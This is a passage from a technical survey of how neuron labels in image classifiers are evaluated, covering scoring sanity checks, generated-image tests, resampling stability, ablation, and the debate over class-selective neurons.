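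Fong and Vedaldi provide better support for assigning concepts to single neurons. For 82 per cent of the concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer, neurons that matched the concept well on their own also tended to have larger weights when neurons were combined to represent it. In the first layer, this was true of only 47 per cent. In later layers, a neuron's own score therefore helps indicate how much it contributes to representing a concept, even when the concept also needs other neurons.

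Neurons also have a practical advantage. They are fixed parts of the network, so it is clear what one is measuring, whereas directions depend on the images and the method used to find them. According to Bağcı and colleagues, a standard sparse autoencoder can produce different features when retrained, and putting its reconstruction into the network changes the network's outputs.

The privileged basis is a good reason to examine neurons first, but the researcher has to check whether each one stands for a single concept. If the images that activate a neuron most form a single group, and the same earlier neurons activate it across classes, one label is reasonable. The neuron's lowest values can show whether the label should also mention an absence. If the images fall into unrelated groups, the researcher has to either average the class gradient separately for each group or study a direction instead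 of the neuron. The same measurements work for a direction v. Its activation is the inner product of v with the layer's activations, and its gradient is the directional derivative that TCAV uses.

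## Ground truth for a neuron's concept and role

To check whether a neuron's label, such as "crosswalk", is right, researchers need an answer that doesn't come from the labelling method. Nobody designs the hidden neurons of a trained network, so there is no specification to check the label against. Researchers have to use neurons or images they know something about independently, and that knowledge usually answers only part of the question.

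### The label and the role need different evidence

Whether a label is correct depends on the set of images used to test it. On the farm photographs, "sheep" and "grass" are both correct labels for the grass neuron.

A neuron's role is harder to establish than its concept, because removing the neuron tests its effect on the class score but not whether that effect depends on the concept. Ground truth for the whole chain from concept to class score requires images in which only the concept changes and a network whose reliance on the concept is known.

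### Output neurons, annotations and raters

Output neurons are the simplest case in which a neuron's concept is known. The training labels fix which class each logit stands for, so a labelling method should name the "zebra" logit "zebra" or something close to it. Researchers often test new methods this way, using a language model to measure how similar the proposed label is to the class name.

However, the class name describes what the network's designers wanted the neuron to detect, which can differ from what it does detect. In the farm example, the "sheep" logit responds more strongly to an empty meadow than to a sheep in a barn. Output neurons also have a named target, which hidden neurons lack, so a method that does well on output neurons may do worse in earlier layers. Concept bottleneck models provide known answers for some hidden neurons, because their designers train these neurons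 to predict annotated concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. But these neurons still differ from ordinary hidden neurons, which have no such target.

Annotated images can be used with any neuron, but only for the concepts that someone has annotated. Human raters can judge any phrase. They usually see only the images that activate the neuron most, because most other images don't show the concept and rating them all would be expensive. As a result, their ratings provide little information about images that show the concept without activating the neuron. Some researchers instead collect descriptions from people and treat these as the correct answers. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable, because a polysemantic neuron or one that detects a graphic pattern may have no single correct description.

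### Generated images

An image generator can produce pictures of almost any label. CoSy (Concept Synthesis), a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues published in 2024, uses this to test labels without annotations. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, describe its three steps:

1. Generate a set of images from the proposed label, for example "polka dots".
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's activations.
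3. Compare the two sets of activations.

CoSy makes the comparison in two ways. One is the AUC, calculated as in INVERT but with generated images as the examples of the concept. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

If the means are 5 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the MAD is 2. The MAD can distinguish between labels whose images all score higher than the controls, while the AUC is 1 for every such label.

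The test's weak point is the generator, which may be unable to draw what the label describes, as happened with "weighted axis" in Zaigrajew and colleagues' tests. It also adds things that usually appear alongside what it draws. A generated image of a sheep will probably include grass, and a neuron that detects grass would then pass the test as a sheep detector.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores labels without generating images. For each neuron, it takes the photographs that activate the neuron most, about 30 in its ImageNet experiments, and crops them to the relevant parts. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. The score of a word is

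score = similarity of the word's vector to the neuron's vector − similarity of an empty prompt's vector to the neuron's vector

Subtracting the empty prompt removes the similarity that any text would have. The neuron gets the best-scoring word as its label, or no label if that score is below a threshold. A high score means that the strongest examples resemble the word according to CLIP, which is not an independent ground truth. Photographs outside the chosen set do not affect the score.

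### Planted concepts

An experimenter can also put a concept into the training images and control how useful it is. Kim and colleagues did this to test TCAV. They wrote a caption on each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. With no noise, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a random word. They trained a separate network for each noise level.

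Adding a useful caption doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, because it can recognise a cab from the picture alone. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network would lose accuracy only if it had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores for the two concepts agreed well with the results. When people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

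In 2019, Yang and Kim built a benchmark of 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object into photographs of ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination. The same images can train one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A pasted dog is essential to the object network but useless to the scene network, because dogs appear equally often in every scene. An explanation should therefore rate the dog as more important in the object network, though the benchmark doesn't establish how important it is in either. Yang and Kim also trained scene networks with dogs in only some of the scene classes. The fewer classes the dog appears in, the better it predicts the scene.

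Kim and colleagues tested concept vectors, and Yang and Kim mainly tested heatmaps, so neither experiment tested single neurons. Both designs establish what a whole network relies on, and many neurons could be involved in reading a caption. The designs would still be useful for checking claims about neurons. If researchers labelled the caption neurons in each of Kim and colleagues' networks and added up those neurons' contributions, the total should fall as the captions became noisier. If it stayed level, the labels or the contributions would be wrong, but the test wouldn't show which neurons the errors came from.

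### One formula for many scores

Most tests of a label end in a number, and researchers have used many different ones. Oikarinen and colleagues show that they share a form. For n images, let a be the list of the neuron's n activations, and let c be a list that has a 1 for every image with the concept and a 0 for every other image. The score is a function of the two lists:

score = s(a, c)

The entries of c can also be probabilities, and each entry can stand for a pixel rather than an image. Evaluations from 19 studies fit this form but differ in the function s, the source of c (annotations, raters, another model or the prompts of an image generator), whether each entry stands for an image or a pixel, and which images they use. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a label should be tested on different images from those used to propose it.

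Several functions need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Two of them are

recall = active images with the concept ÷ all active images

precision = active images with the concept ÷ all images with the concept

Precision and recall here describe the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. Raters who look only at the top images measure recall. The 80 per cent rule in Concept Induction measures precision, which is the same as coverage.

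A small example shows how such scores can fail. Suppose a neuron detects wheels, and a researcher compares three labels on eight images:

| Image | Activation | "Wheel" | "Bicycle" | "Vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cart | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rowing boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canoe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
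| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Wheel" is right, "bicycle" is too narrow and "vehicle" is too broad. If any activation above zero counts as active, the scores are:

| Score | "Wheel" | "Bicycle" | "Vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

"Vehicle" has perfect recall because every active image shows a vehicle. "Bicycle" has perfect precision and AUC because the one bicycle activates the neuron more than anything else. "Wheel" scores higher than every other concept only on IoU and correlation.

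### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this observation into two tests of the scores themselves. Both start from a label that fits the neuron and then damage the list c:

- The missing labels test changes each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test changes randomly chosen zeros to 1 until there are about twice as many ones, which imitates a label that is too broad.

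A sound score should fall both times. The researchers rescaled every score to a range of 0 to 1 and counted a drop of more than 0.001 as a fall. They tested 18 scores on neurons and other units from eight settings, including image classifiers and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of the neurons in every test.

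The table shows the results on real networks for nine of the scores. The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers scored neurons with known concepts, such as output neurons, against every candidate label. A value of 1 means all correct pairs scored higher than all incorrect ones, and random scores would give a value near 0.

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Separation of correct from incorrect labels |
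|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Of the 18 scores, only IoU, AUPRC, cosine similarity, correlation and the F1 score passed. The F1 score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU because it equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

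Most failures occur because most concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a concept and a neuron is active on exactly those ten, always at the same strength. Removing five of the ten labels leaves five labelled images. Each ties with the five that lost their labels and ranks above the other 9,990, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels and the neuron still agree on the 9,990 images without the concept. IoU excludes those images, so it falls to 0.5. In the simulations, the AUC passed the missing labels test when at least 1 per cent of images showed the concept and failed it when the share was 0.1 per cent or less.

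Some researchers save effort by computing correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random images. Correlation then fails the extra labels test, because so many of the images strongly activate the neuron that the score behaves like recall. Weighting the sampled images to correct the sampling bias avoids this problem and still saves effort.

The tests remove and add labels at random, while real mistakes follow the meaning of words. When Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, they got almost the same results. They also connect the tests to the familiar errors of choosing a label that is too narrow, such as only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts, or too broad, such as "bird" for a neuron that responds only to flying birds.

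Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, yet it changes when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, which doesn't affect what the neuron distinguishes. The last column of the table is also only a rough guide. Precision scores nearly as well as IoU in that column, although it fails the missing labels test badly. This may be because one class name seldom includes another, so few of the candidate labels were merely too narrow.

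These results weaken several of the tests described so far. The images that confirmed the Concept Induction labels can't rule out narrower ones, since pictures of crosswalks at night might activate the crosswalk neuron just as reliably. CoSy's two scores also fail the missing labels test. They suit CoSy because its control photographs may contain the concept without being marked as such, which has little effect on a score that is insensitive to missing labels. But because of that insensitivity, the scores can't show that a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall with human raters, then combining them into an F1 score. As far as they know, no study with human raters has used a score that passes both checks.

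### How many images are enough

A good score can still lead to the wrong concept if it is computed on too few images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds this error by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse, where the search is for a concept that fits a given neuron instead of a network that fits a given concept. The theory that bounds the difference between training and test accuracy therefore also applies to labelling.

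For a list of m concepts and n randomly drawn images, the measured accuracy of every label lies within r of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where

r = √(ln(2m ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

The label with the best measured score is then at most 2r worse than the best label in the list. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.010. Lengthening the list to 20,000 concepts would raise r only to 0.012.

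For the AUC, the formula uses ρ(1 − ρ)n instead of n, where ρ is the share of images with the concept. If only one image in 1,000 shows the concept, r rises to 0.33 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. For IoU, n is the number of images that activate the neuron, show the concept, or do both. With 2,500 such images, r is about 0.046.

Accuracy fails both sanity checks, although it seems the best choice by this standard and its estimates settled fastest in the paper's simulations. The guarantee is also uninformative for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1 per cent of images and a label fits a completely different 0.1 per cent. The label is wrong every time the neuron is active, yet its accuracy is 0.998. The guarantee allows an error of 2r = 0.02, ten times the 0.002 difference in accuracy between this label and a perfect one.

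The bound also applies only to images from the same source and to concepts on the list. More farm photographs would make the score for "sheep" more precise without revealing that the neuron detects grass.

### Stability under resampling

The same paper measures how much a neuron's label depends on which images are in the probing set. Its procedure draws a new set of the same size from the original images, with repeats allowed, and labels the neuron again. After 100 runs, the share that produced each label indicates how stable that label is. The activations need computing only once, so with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took about 30 per cent longer than a single run.

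The table shows the average share of runs that produced the most common label, and the average number of different labels needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

| Network | Network Dissection, agreement | Network Dissection, labels needed | CLIP-Dissect, agreement | CLIP-Dissect, labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
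| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A published label is thus often one of several that slightly different photographs would have produced. Some of this variation may be harmless, because two runs can produce near-synonyms.

The paper proposes reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding labels from the most common down until they cover, say, 95 of the 100 runs. The right label can be missing from this set only if at most five runs chose it. That would almost never happen if each run independently had at least a 50 per cent chance of finding the right label. The argument assumes that the right label is on the list of candidate labels and scores better than every other label by a fixed margin.

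The formal guarantee needs correcting because its printed lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right label falls as the set covers more runs. The bound reaches zero when the set covers every run, which is the safest case. Although a label that changes between runs gives good reason for distrust, getting the same label each time is only weak evidence that it is right, because the runs all resample the same photographs and so aren't independent tests. The watermark neuron that INVERT first labelled "African chameleon" could get that label in every run if the photographs had no labels for watermarks.

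### Selecting and verifying labels

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on new images in its labelling method. The method first drops neurons without a clear preference, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 most activating images, groups similar crops and uses CLIP to propose two labels per group. An image generator then generates pictures of each label. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original photographs do.

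One neuron in a ResNet-18 had two proposed concepts, both drawn from its top images. Pictures of a curly, dense coat had an activation rate of 0.98, while pictures of small round beards had a rate of only 0.26, so the method rejected the beard concept. This test is stricter than the one in Concept Induction, which counted any activation above zero.

On a ResNet-50, the method's mean activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Much of this gap arises because the researchers discard every label that scores below the method's initial mean, then recompute the mean. If four labels score 90, 80, 40 and 30, their mean is 60, and dropping the lower two raises it to 85 without improving any label. Without the verification step, the method's mean was 72.9 per cent, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. Leaving out the neurons that are hardest to label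 raises this figure too.

Labels for output neurons can be compared with the known class names without using the activation rate, and on this test the new method's advantage nearly disappears. With the same word list, the similarity between proposed labels and class names was 0.791 for the new method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect by one measure, and 0.455 and 0.446 by another. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so a label that is much too narrow can still pass.

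A generator's pictures may differ from the images the network was trained on. The mean activation rate was 75.5 per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. A low rate can therefore result from this difference rather than from a wrong label.

### Searching for labels and removing the named object

LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated images to search for a label as well as to test it. A language model receives a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the new concept's score. LINE repeats this ten times, and the language model then proposes a summary of the best concepts. For one neuron in a ResNet-50, the best starting concept was "pool table", with a score of 0.88. The third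 proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and became the label. On average, a quarter of the final labels were new proposals, and the rest came from the starting vocabulary.

LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But LINE chooses labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and CoSy scores labels by the same criterion, using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, its average AUC fell slightly, to 0.93.

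They also tested the labels with a score that passes both sanity checks. A model similar to CLIP rated how well each ordinary photograph fits the label, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations. LINE again had the highest average correlation, 0.047, compared with 0.024 for both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.041 and beat LINE on both networks trained on scenes. Errors in the ratings may partly explain these low correlations, but even labels with a nearly perfect AUC predicted very little of how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs. The search raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047.

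After generating images of the concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues tested removing it. They took photographs that strongly activate a neuron and told an image-editing model to remove only the object named in the neuron's label. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another brought the activations of the corresponding neurons close to zero. Altering or removing a barometer reduced a third neuron's activation.

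This comes closer to the experiment needed in the sheep example, because the background stays the same. If removing the sheep left the neuron as active as before, the label "sheep" would be wrong, even if it had scored well on generated pictures. The evidence so far consists of selected examples rather than totals. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and one removal that looked successful raised the activation. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered activations by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photograph would show how much of a drop comes from the editing.

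The experiment tests the neuron's label but not its role, because it records only the neuron's activation. The same pairs of images could test both. In a photograph of a sheep on grass, a researcher could replace the grass with gravel and record the sheep logit along with the grass neuron's activation. The researcher could then run the edited image again with that neuron held at its original activation and measure how much of the drop in the logit is reversed. In the simple sheep classifier, the logit would fall from 14 to 4 and return to 14, so the grass neuron would account for the whole effect. In a real network, other neurons would also respond to the grass, so the logit would probably recover only partly.

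## Ablation: whether removing a neuron does what its gradient predicts

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, running the network again and measuring how the output changes. It is the most direct test of whether the network uses the neuron. Setting the neuron to zero also shows how accurately the product of its activation and gradient estimates the resulting drop in the class score.

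However, an accurate estimate doesn't confirm the neuron's label. Removing the grass neuron lowers the sheep logit as predicted even if the neuron is mislabeled "sheep".

### Choosing a replacement value

The simplest replacement is zero, which has the same weakness as a zero baseline for contributions. If a neuron is always active, some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value itself.

Another option is to replace the neuron's activation with its mean over many images. This removes the neuron's information about the particular image but keeps the later layers' average input the same. A third is resampling, which uses the neuron's activation on another image chosen at random. The replacement is then always a value the neuron really produces, although its combination with the neighbouring neurons' activations may be one that no image would produce. The result also depends on which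 image is drawn, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

Suppose a wheel neuron has a weight of 2 to the car logit. Its activation is 5 on cars, which make up a tenth of the images, and 0 on everything else, so its mean activation is 0.5.

| Replacement | Change in car logit, photograph of a car | Change in car logit, photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 0 |
| Mean | −9 | +1 |
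| Resampled | −10 in nine draws out of ten, otherwise 0 | 0 in nine draws out of ten, otherwise +10 |

Replacing a wheel neuron's activation with its mean adds a little false evidence of wheels to every photograph without a car. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues removed growing numbers of neurons from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing activations with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero, and false evidence of this kind may be the reason.

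### Choosing what to remove and what to measure

Removing one neuron can have no effect because another does the same job, as with the two redundant wheel neurons. Removing many at once shows what the group contributes, but it also takes the network further from any state it was in during training. Removing more neurons doesn't always do more damage. In the 2015 face-recognition study, the error for one person rose and then fell as more neurons were removed.

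The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on the choice of output. Accuracy changes only when a prediction goes from right to wrong or back. If the logit for "car" on a car image is 10 above the next highest, lowering it by 8 leaves the prediction correct, but if the margin is 1, lowering it by 2 makes the prediction wrong. A neuron can therefore contribute to a class's logit on every image without its removal affecting accuracy. Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide a large drop in one of them.

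### How well activation times gradient predicts removal

Pruning makes a network smaller and faster by removing neurons permanently, so it needs a cheap way to find those that matter least. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used activation times gradient for this. They took the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of a class score. For an activation map with M positions, the score on one image is

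score = |sum of activation × gradient over all positions| ÷ M

and the neuron's score is the average over images. To check it, they removed each of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional neurons in turn and recorded the absolute change in the loss. They did the same with AlexNet.

The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each predictor and the measured change, averaged over layers. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

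| Network and photographs | Activation × gradient | Mean activation | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

On the bird and flower photographs, the product of a neuron's activation and gradient predicted the effect of removing the neuron better than activations or weights did. The four networks tested on these photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a small collection of images. On ImageNet, the size of a neuron's weights predicted the effect almost exactly as well as the product did, and it can be computed without images.

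The agreement also varied between layers. In VGG-16 on birds, the correlation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked neurons from all layers together, the correlations fell to between 0.02 and 0.37. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised them to between 0.55 and 0.78.

Part of this problem may come from dividing by M. Removing a neuron affects every position in its map, so the first-order estimate should sum over positions, not average them. With VGG-16's usual input size, a map has 50,176 positions in the first layer and 196 in the last convolutional layer, so the division shrinks first-layer scores 256 times as much as last-layer scores. It doesn't affect rankings within a layer, because all maps in a layer have the same size.

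The correlations don't test whether the gradient correctly predicts the sign of the change in loss, because the score and the measured change are both absolute values. Molchanov and colleagues dropped the sign because gradients of the loss average out to nearly zero by the end of training. But they took the absolute value for each image before averaging the score, and averaged the measured change before taking its absolute value. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 on half the images and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the measured change is zero, but the score can be large.

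A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. In VGG-16 on birds, the average training loss was 0.0046, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5 per cent for the correct class. At that confidence, softmax saturation makes all the gradients very small, so the product could greatly underestimate the effect of removing a neuron and still rank the neurons correctly.

The measured effect of removing a single neuron is also an imperfect guide to pruning. Removing certain neurons individually lowered the loss, but accuracy held up better when the researchers started pruning with the neurons that had the smallest absolute effect than when they started with those that lowered the loss. Evidently, the effect of removing several neurons is not just the sum of their individual effects.

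*Shannon observables* (2025) reports the drop in accuracy from removing each neuron in three five-neuron layers of ten small networks that classify handwritten digits. None of five standard measures, including the size of a neuron's weights and activations, correlated significantly with this drop in all three layers. A new measure based on information theory did, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. Layers of five neurons leave little room for redundancy, so the result may not carry over to a layer of 512.

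Researchers who study language models call the same estimate attribution patching. The exact test, activation patching, replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of its error to the nonlinear response of later layers. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the full range of measured effects. In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that passes information between words) ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the estimate. Adding a term for the curvature of the output moved it up to 12th, but in one small model the same correction raised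 the average error from 22 to 47 per cent unless it was applied in several steps. *AtP* (2024) finds that the estimate can miss important components because gradients describe attention poorly when it is saturated, and because large positive and negative effects can cancel out.

### The dispute over selective neurons

If neurons that respond to one thing are the ones a network relies on, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this for neurons that respond to one class. They defined

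class selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

where m is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most and r is its mean activation on all other classes. If m is 4 and r is 1, the class selectivity is 0.6. This differs from selectivity for a concept. A neuron that detects snow may respond to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it can be highly selective for snow but only moderately selective for any class.

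Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and measured the increase in the loss on test images. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the loss less. They concluded that highly class-selective neurons might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers. They noted that they had not tested selectivity for features.

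Analyzing neurons from different layers together may account for some of the negative correlation. Class selectivity rose with depth, while removing a neuron did more damage in early layers, and these two trends alone would make the least selective neurons look the most important. Within the later layers, class selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much accuracy fell in each class after removing a neuron. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls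 lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. An invented example with 100 classes shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Neuron | Damage when removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Largest fall in any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective | 30 points in one class | 0.3 points | 30 points |
| Unselective | 1 point in every class | 1 point | 1 point |

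The same reversal appeared in AlexNet trained on Places. Removing a more class-selective neuron hurt overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but hurt the worst-affected class more.

The largest fall in any class is a noisy measure, however, because the worst result among many classes is partly due to chance. Suppose that removing a neuron changes the outcome on a random 5 per cent of images, with gains as likely as losses. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class, some class would probably lose 10 points by chance alone. With the 365 Places classes and 200 images per class, the largest loss would be about 5 points. On Places, more than half the neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer caused a largest fall of over 10 points when removed, which is harder to attribute to chance.

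Two further findings support the view that the damage is specific. The worst-affected classes usually matched what the neuron responded to, while the classes that improved had no such connection. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing random directions, which combine many neurons, did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single neurons did. This supports the privileged-basis argument that single-neuron directions are special.

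They also used activations to predict which class removing a neuron would harm most. They trained a classifier on neurons from three copies of the network, giving it each neuron's IoU scores for all of Network Dissection's concepts. On neurons from two other copies, the classifier was right 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for uniform random guessing. A neuron's activations are therefore useful evidence of which class depends on it most, although the classifier was wrong for most neurons.

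Bau and colleagues found the same concentration in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow neuron alone lowered accuracy on the class by 9 to 10 per cent. The next table shows the effect of removing larger groups, which the researchers ranked on training images and tested on new ones.

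| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two accuracy columns have different scales. The first gives ski resorts and other scenes equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. This makes the drop from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent larger than it looks: if the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the share of ski resorts it recognises falls from about 63 per cent to about 7 per cent. Over all 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important neurons reduced this accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average.

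The neurons that mattered to many classes matched concepts best, while those that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. A good concept detector may therefore have low class selectivity, which is another reason the finding of Morcos and colleagues doesn't show whether concept detectors matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons that were more selective for edge orientation did reduce accuracy more.

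The measure explains much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the main AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues did not. Both groups found that batch normalisation reduces how much single neurons specialise in particular classes. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had an even stronger effect when Zhou and colleagues applied it to the fifth layer. With dropout, removing any single neuron did little damage to any class, and fewer neurons matched a concept.

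Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop class-selective neurons. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need class selectivity, and it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important during the first epochs. This doesn't contradict the ablation results, because a network that could have worked without a bed detector may still rely on the one it has.

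### Averaging over groups of neurons

Testing every group of neurons is impossible in a large network, but one can sample. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, remove all the neurons in a random order, note how much accuracy the network loses when each one goes, and repeat this with many orders. If V(S) is the accuracy with only the neurons in S working, then

value of neuron i = average of V(S with i) − V(S) over all orders

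where S is the set of neurons that remain after i has gone. Two redundant neurons therefore share the credit equally, as the two wheel neurons did.

They applied this to the 17,216 convolutional neurons of Inception-v3, replacing each removed neuron's output with its mean to preserve the average signal. To save time, they stopped each run once accuracy collapsed and drew further samples only for neurons whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

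Removing the 10 neurons with the highest values lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random neurons made no difference. A network can therefore depend heavily on a small group of neurons even when removing almost any single neuron has little effect.

V can also be the accuracy on a single class. Ghorbani and Zou set aside the neurons that mattered most for overall accuracy and found small groups that mattered for particular classes. An important neuron for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, much like the concept vector that Kim and colleagues found. Removing the top ten neurons for "carousel" left accuracy on that class at 20 per cent, compared with 64 per cent after removing the top ten by conductance.

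That comparison favours the new method, because its values are computed by removing neurons and the test also removes neurons, using the same replacement. Conductance divides up a score without removing anything. The new method's values are also averaged over networks that have already lost many other neurons, so they don't predict what will happen when one neuron is removed from an intact network.

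### How much of the effect comes from the top images

A neuron's label usually describes the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the output comes from those images. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the impact on every image in the ImageNet validation set. They defined impact as the average of the relative changes in accuracy and loss, then calculated what share of the total absolute impact came from the images with the highest activation.

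| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Last block of layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has nearly eight times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that a label based on them describes about 1.5 per cent of the neuron's effect on the output. CLIP-Dissect's best similarity function relies on the top 100 images, and some other methods use only 15.

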